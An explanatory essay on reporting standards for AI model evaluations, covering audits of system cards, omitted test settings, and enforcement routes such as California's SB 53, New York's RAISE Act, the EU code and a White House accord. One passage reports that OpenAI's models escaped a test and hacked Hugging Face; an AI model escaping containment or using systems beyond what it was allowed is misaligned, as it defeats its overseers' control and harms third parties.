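Comparable audits of this year's reports are only beginning. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares a 2026 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, so it can track Anthropic's reporting over time.

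*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that argues for stricter rules. Its discussion of Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April is a case study, not an audit. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AISI published its own evaluation. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk report and relied heavily on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe at the time.

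The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies, which averaged 40 points out of 100. It found that none of the major developers adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with test questions. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. A low score for a company that didn't take part may partly reflect what the team could find.

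### Academic papers that test old models

Academics publish many more evaluations than developers do, and their papers have a further problem. For *Frontier Lag* (posted in May 2026, revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used an AI model to sort 112,303 records and extract details from the 18,574 papers that qualified. Two people checked a sample of the model's output.

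One audit compared the best model in each paper with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests, using an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. A paper's best model will be even further behind by the time anyone reads the paper.

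The direction of this result is solid, but its size is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave the date of the tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a year and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, but the true gap could easily be a third of the headline figure.

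A study of an old model such as GPT-4 can be accurate about that model, but generalizing from it is a problem. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a whole instead of the model tested. They did not find that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models, a pattern they had suspected and that would have made the literature too pessimistic.

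Only 36 of the 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. Many recent models can "reason" at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off, but only 21.2% of papers on such models reported whether it was on. Of papers on models that can use tools such as web search, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them.

Medicine's long experience with checklists seems to have helped a little. The date of testing appeared in 28% of medical papers, compared with 5% of coding papers. But medical papers were no more likely to disclose every setting (1.3%, against 2.4% of coding papers). Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals. Nearly all named the model version, but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 6% said whether the model had web access.

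### Evaluations that companies don't publish

Audits of published reports can't cover the tests that companies keep private, which may be the ones that matter most to their decisions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks in companies or universities. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations did not use published benchmarks and relied instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies seldom share these evaluations or let outsiders examine them.

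The interviews suggest possible reasons but don't establish them. One person described internal testing as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts", so any written account would quickly go out of date. Another thought a test question is valid only until somebody shares it, because developers will soon train on it. Benchmark builders also had little contact with the people they were building for. One had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive after hearing nothing about whether anyone used it.

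Five interviewees, mostly from the researchers' own networks, are weak evidence about the industry. But if their accounts are even roughly right, readers would still not know about much of the testing that companies act on, even with a perfect checklist for published benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that companies at least publish a general description of their internal methods, which they could do without revealing any test questions.

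### Which omissions can change a score

The best candidates for a reporting requirement are details that can change a result. A long list of missing details doesn't by itself justify requiring all of them.

**Answer format and scoring.** OpenAI's o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the virology test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. The early version also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

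OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version. An auditor can credit the company for that without knowing whether the test was any good. In this case, the test may have been so easy that it couldn't distinguish the two models. Audits can establish what a report omits, but to find out whether the evaluation was sound, someone has to examine the test or run it again.

**Prompts and sampling.** Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which found that model rankings could change with the prompt format, sampling settings, random seed and even hardware. Changes in ranking are a particular problem because many people read benchmark results only to see which model is ahead.

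**Tools and effort.** They also cite METR's 2024 finding that on some agent tasks, how testers set up the model mattered much more than which version they tested. In July 2026 OpenAI published a post, archived by ConductAtlas, entitled "How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark". The GPT-5.5 system card is another sign that developers take setup seriously. In it, OpenAI (2026) generally applies the model's safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra parallel computation, but tests Pro separately where that setting could materially affect the risks.

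The arithmetic in the 62% example already shows how much extra attempts can raise a score, so this effect hardly needs an experiment.

In one illustration, *Frontier Lag* starts with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools, that reduce it to 9.9%. Readers should be wary of this result because six of the nine steps are estimates interpolated from other comparisons, and each of the three measured steps also switches to an older model. The illustration shows how several small handicaps can multiply, but it doesn't measure the effect of any one setting.

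Together, these results give AI evaluators reasonable grounds for requiring reports to state the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring method. AI evaluation doesn't yet have an equivalent of the 1995 study by Schulz and colleagues, in which an omission was itself a warning sign. None of the audits described here tested whether scores are higher when a report leaves out a setting.

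The *Evaluation Cards* database would be a natural place to look, though only 1,763 of its 50,461 combinations have all the basic settings. The researchers would also have to separate different kinds of test. A developer who wants to show that a model is good at coding has a reason not to report a generous set-up, such as one that allows many attempts. When the aim is to show that a model can't help make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, so the developer has a reason not to report a weak set-up. If the researchers pooled the two kinds of test, the biases could cancel out and the omissions would seem to make no difference.

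## Who could require an AI evaluation checklist, and how often it would need revision

Even a well-chosen list of required details will do little if developers can ignore it. Medical researchers can't easily ignore their rules, because they need someone else's approval at several points in a trial.

### Who can refuse a medical researcher

An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, and a journal editor decides whether to publish the result. In 2013, for example, Britain's Health Research Authority made public registration a condition of ethical approval.

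Journals had already used this power to greater effect. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group that includes the editors of several leading journals. In 2005, it began requiring researchers who wanted to publish a new clinical trial to register it before enrolling the first patient. Zarin, Tse and Ide found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714.

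It probably helped that an editor can check for a registration number in seconds. The quality of the entries was harder to enforce. Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials in articles from 2008 and found that fewer than half had been registered before they ended and with a clear main outcome.

AI developers can test their models and publish the results without any of these people. A company pays for its own tests, most of which involve no human participants, and posts the model report on its own website. If the report leaves out the prompts, no editor can send it back. Anyone who wants to require a checklist therefore has to control something else that developers want, such as access to a market or a large contract.

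The table shows the main candidates in early December 2026.

| Gatekeeper | Whom it binds | Stage | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research conferences | People who submit papers | After the study | Rejection | Some already use checklists |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Release of a model | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same group | Release of a model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
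| Illinois's SB 315 | The same group | Release of a model, plus a yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers who sign it | Before a model goes on sale | Fines under the EU's AI Act | The Act set August 2026 as the start of fines |
| White House accord | Six companies | Fixed dates | None | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |
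| Government buyers | Companies that sell to them | Before purchase | Loss of the contract | US agencies can ask for model cards |
| Evaluators' contracts | Developers who hire the evaluator | Before testing | Breach of contract | Terms vary |

### Conferences, buyers and evaluators

NeurIPS has had a paper checklist since 2021. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they report error bars, and briefly explain each answer. Answering no doesn't lead to automatic rejection, but the conference can reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. A conference could easily add questions about the number of attempts or the prompts to its checklist. This would help with academic evaluations, but it wouldn't affect a model report that a developer never submits to a conference.

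Government buyers can set requirements for developers directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December the White House budget office told agencies to request documents such as model cards from sellers, and it could add a completed checklist to that request. But an agency that badly wants a product may accept a poorly completed checklist, and the July order shows that governments can also use purchasing rules for political ends.

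An evaluator's contract could require the developer to state the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts whenever it quotes a score. This would take little effort, and the evaluator could insist on it before starting work. But a developer can hire a less demanding evaluator, so the term would work best if all the respected evaluators used it.

### What the state laws require

The three state laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report when they release a model, and a system card is enough if it includes all the required information. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists what the report must summarize: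 the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much it involved third-party evaluators, and other steps it took under its safety framework.

A company could probably comply by writing that model X scored 62% on benchmark Y, which was below its threshold for concern. The list doesn't mention prompts, tools or attempts. The requirement also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to the coding score that a company advertises to customers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control.

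A checklist could also become binding indirectly, through a company's own safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase that also appears in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. They must then follow their own framework. If a company's framework promises that its risk reports will follow a named checklist, the state can fine the company for ignoring it, even though no legislator voted on the checklist. From 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will also check each year whether companies comply, and a checklist would give them specific items to check.

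The same rule gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A promise to "consider relevant best practices" is almost impossible to break. New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle such practices. The Illinois law lacks those words, so New York officials may find it slightly easier than Illinois officials to object to a vague answer.

The fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the attorney general sue, and Illinois has the same restriction. A public lawsuit may worry a company more than the fine. New York, at least, seems to be preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state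 opened registration for developers in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later.

New York also has a stronger power than fines, because *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A state office decides what the statement must contain. Illinois has a similar rule, though the items its law lists are mostly names, addresses and owners. It is an open legal question whether either state's office could require the statement to describe how a company tested its model.

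Companies' attitudes to these laws can change. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

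### Brussels and the White House

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. But signing is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is compulsory. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the AI Office a report that covers their evaluations. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, roughly 200 times the maximum for one violation in New York or Illinois.

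If the AI Office expected companies to use a checklist, most would probably comply. But the full report goes to officials. Companies need only publish a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the public might not learn much more than it does now.

The White House accord is formally weaker but more immediate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

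These minimum standards are also internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the controls should ensure models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". None of the commitments with deadlines involves publishing an evaluation. However, six auditors will soon need criteria for judging safety tests, and if a good checklist is available when they start, some may use it to save time.

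### How quickly a checklist would go out of date

CONSORT was revised after five years, then nine, then 15. That looks much too slow for AI. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and said in February 2026, about 18 months later, that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

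But SWE-bench Verified is a test, not a reporting checklist. A checklist item on whether a model could have seen the questions in training would have been as useful in 2024 as in 2026. It might have helped readers notice sooner that the benchmark was failing.

The settings that matter change over time. A checklist from 2021 would probably have included the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt. There was little reason then to cover how long the model could reason before answering, or how much time and money an agent could spend on a task. Some reasoning models don't let outside users set the temperature, so an item that once seemed essential is now pointless for those models.

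This suggests a stable core with separate modules that change more often. The core could cover:

- the exact model and the date of the test
- who ran the test and who paid
- the number of questions and of attempts
- how the testers scored the answers, and who checked the scoring
- what happened to questions the model didn't finish

One module could cover the tools and time limits for agents, another the checks on AI graders, and a third the removal of safeguards in tests for dangerous abilities. CONSORT's extensions work similarly, but they have accumulated. To prevent this, each AI module could expire, perhaps 18 months after publication, and evaluators could then stop using it unless somebody had renewed it. A useful module might lapse because nobody paid for the review.

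A full Delphi would be too slow for the modules. Even at a quick pace, Evals-Consensus took about a year from literature search to guidance. A small standing group could update the modules after a short public comment period and use the Delphi only for the core. WHO's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs is a precedent for such frequent revision.

Frequent revision creates a legal problem if companies' frameworks refer to the checklist. If a framework names the 2027 edition, the company may still be following it in 2030. If it names "the current edition", whoever revises the checklist can change the company's legal duties without asking the company or the legislature. Naming a specific edition seems safer, because New York and Illinois already require large developers to review their frameworks every year. California has also planned for change, but only in whom its law covers. Section 22757.14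 of its Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

### Information that developers can't publish

Some honest answers to a checklist would help a competitor or an attacker. The New York and Illinois laws let a developer redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

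Illinois adds further levels of access, so different people see different amounts:

- **The public** gets the model report, a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.
- **State officials** also get confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from the company's own use of its models.
- **The auditor** gets all the unredacted material it reasonably needs, although the company can require it to read the material on site and take no copies.

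The law gives officials a right only to the redacted audit report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees everything, which makes its independence more important.

A checklist could use the same approach by stating who should see the answer to each item. For a private test about biological weapons, the public could learn how many questions there were, who wrote them, how human experts scored and how many attempts the model had. Only the auditor would read the questions. The checklist should also name a few items that developers must always publish, because "trade secret" can be interpreted broadly. A company might have a good reason to hide a prompt it spent months developing, but there seems to be little reason to hide the number of attempts.

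Confidential reports are more useful if the right officials can share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Secrecy can also go too far. A June 2026 executive order required a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the government for keeping the framework secret. Outsiders learn very little from hearing that officials examined a model if they don't know what officials look for.

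### Letting software fill in the record

*Evaluation Cards* questions whether evaluators will fill in another form, because checklists completed by hand duplicate work that developers already do for system cards, and few people have adopted earlier ones. It proposes that software copy the details from the logs that testing programs produce. Illinois may encourage this automation, because large developers there must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

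A log has an advantage over a form because it records the setting that the program actually used. By contrast, many authors at *PLOS ONE* completed a checklist and still left the information out of the paper. Software can also show exactly what a score refers to. For example, the record in *Evaluation Cards* traces GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" to a collection of benchmarks, then to a benchmark called MATH-500, then to its advanced questions, and finally to the scoring rule, which is accuracy. A log is also easier to revise, because programmers can add a new setting to the testing software when it starts to matter, and evaluators don't have to learn a new form.

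The team deliberately leaves out items such as commitments testers made before a run, pilot runs and changes partway through. Published records seldom mention these, so the team thinks they belong in linked documents such as preregistrations. Unfortunately, these are also where testers have the most freedom to improve a result.

For example, suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and the scores vary by chance around 60%, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten scores will be about 63% on average. If the team publishes only that run, readers will get the wrong impression even though the log is completely accurate.

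Software also can't show why testers dropped some questions, or whether they had good reason to trust an AI grader. It makes sense to let software record the settings and to ask testers a few questions that only they can answer, such as how many versions of the test they ran, whether they changed anything after seeing results, and which results they left out. Someone outside the team could check a list that short against the full logs.

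### Whether to call it a standard

If regulators and buyers begin to rely on a checklist, people will probably start calling it a standard. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations already benefit from being called standards without having earned the name. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognized body typically approves. Most benchmarks don't meet this definition. A company or research group often builds a benchmark by itself, and sometimes the company also sells the product it measures.

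They point out that people in other industries agree on a standard first and then use tests to find out who meets it. Car regulators, for example, might decide that passengers should survive a crash at a certain speed, and then design a crash test. In AI the test often comes first, and people treat a good score as if it met a standard that nobody has agreed on.

Abdu and Jacobs think companies gain undeserved authority by writing tests for subjects such as child safety or election misinformation, because they begin to look like experts on those subjects. They also think this can delay regulation. In testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said that AI testing was "in its infancy", and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for doing more technical research before regulating.

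The state laws partly support their worry. The Illinois law doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices", so a brief from a handful of AI companies might qualify.

The best reply is that a reporting checklist is more modest than a benchmark, because it only sets out how to describe a test. If many organizations agree on it by a stated procedure, it comes much closer to NIST's definition of a standard. A government can require companies to explain how they tested a model even before good tests exist, and the explanations would help outsiders see how crude the tests are. Abdu and Jacobs's position allows for such a checklist, since they want real standards to come before evaluations and want the public interest represented when people write those standards.

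This reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide which harms to test for and whose safety counts. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A company could complete every item on a checklist for a test that measures the wrong thing, then advertise that it had met the standard. The checklist could open with a warning against such claims.

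The choice of panel also matters. CONSORT's latest survey included a few patient representatives, but it isn't obvious who would speak for the people AI systems affect. Organizers could recruit some of these people, such as teachers or benefit claimants, before the next revision of a checklist.
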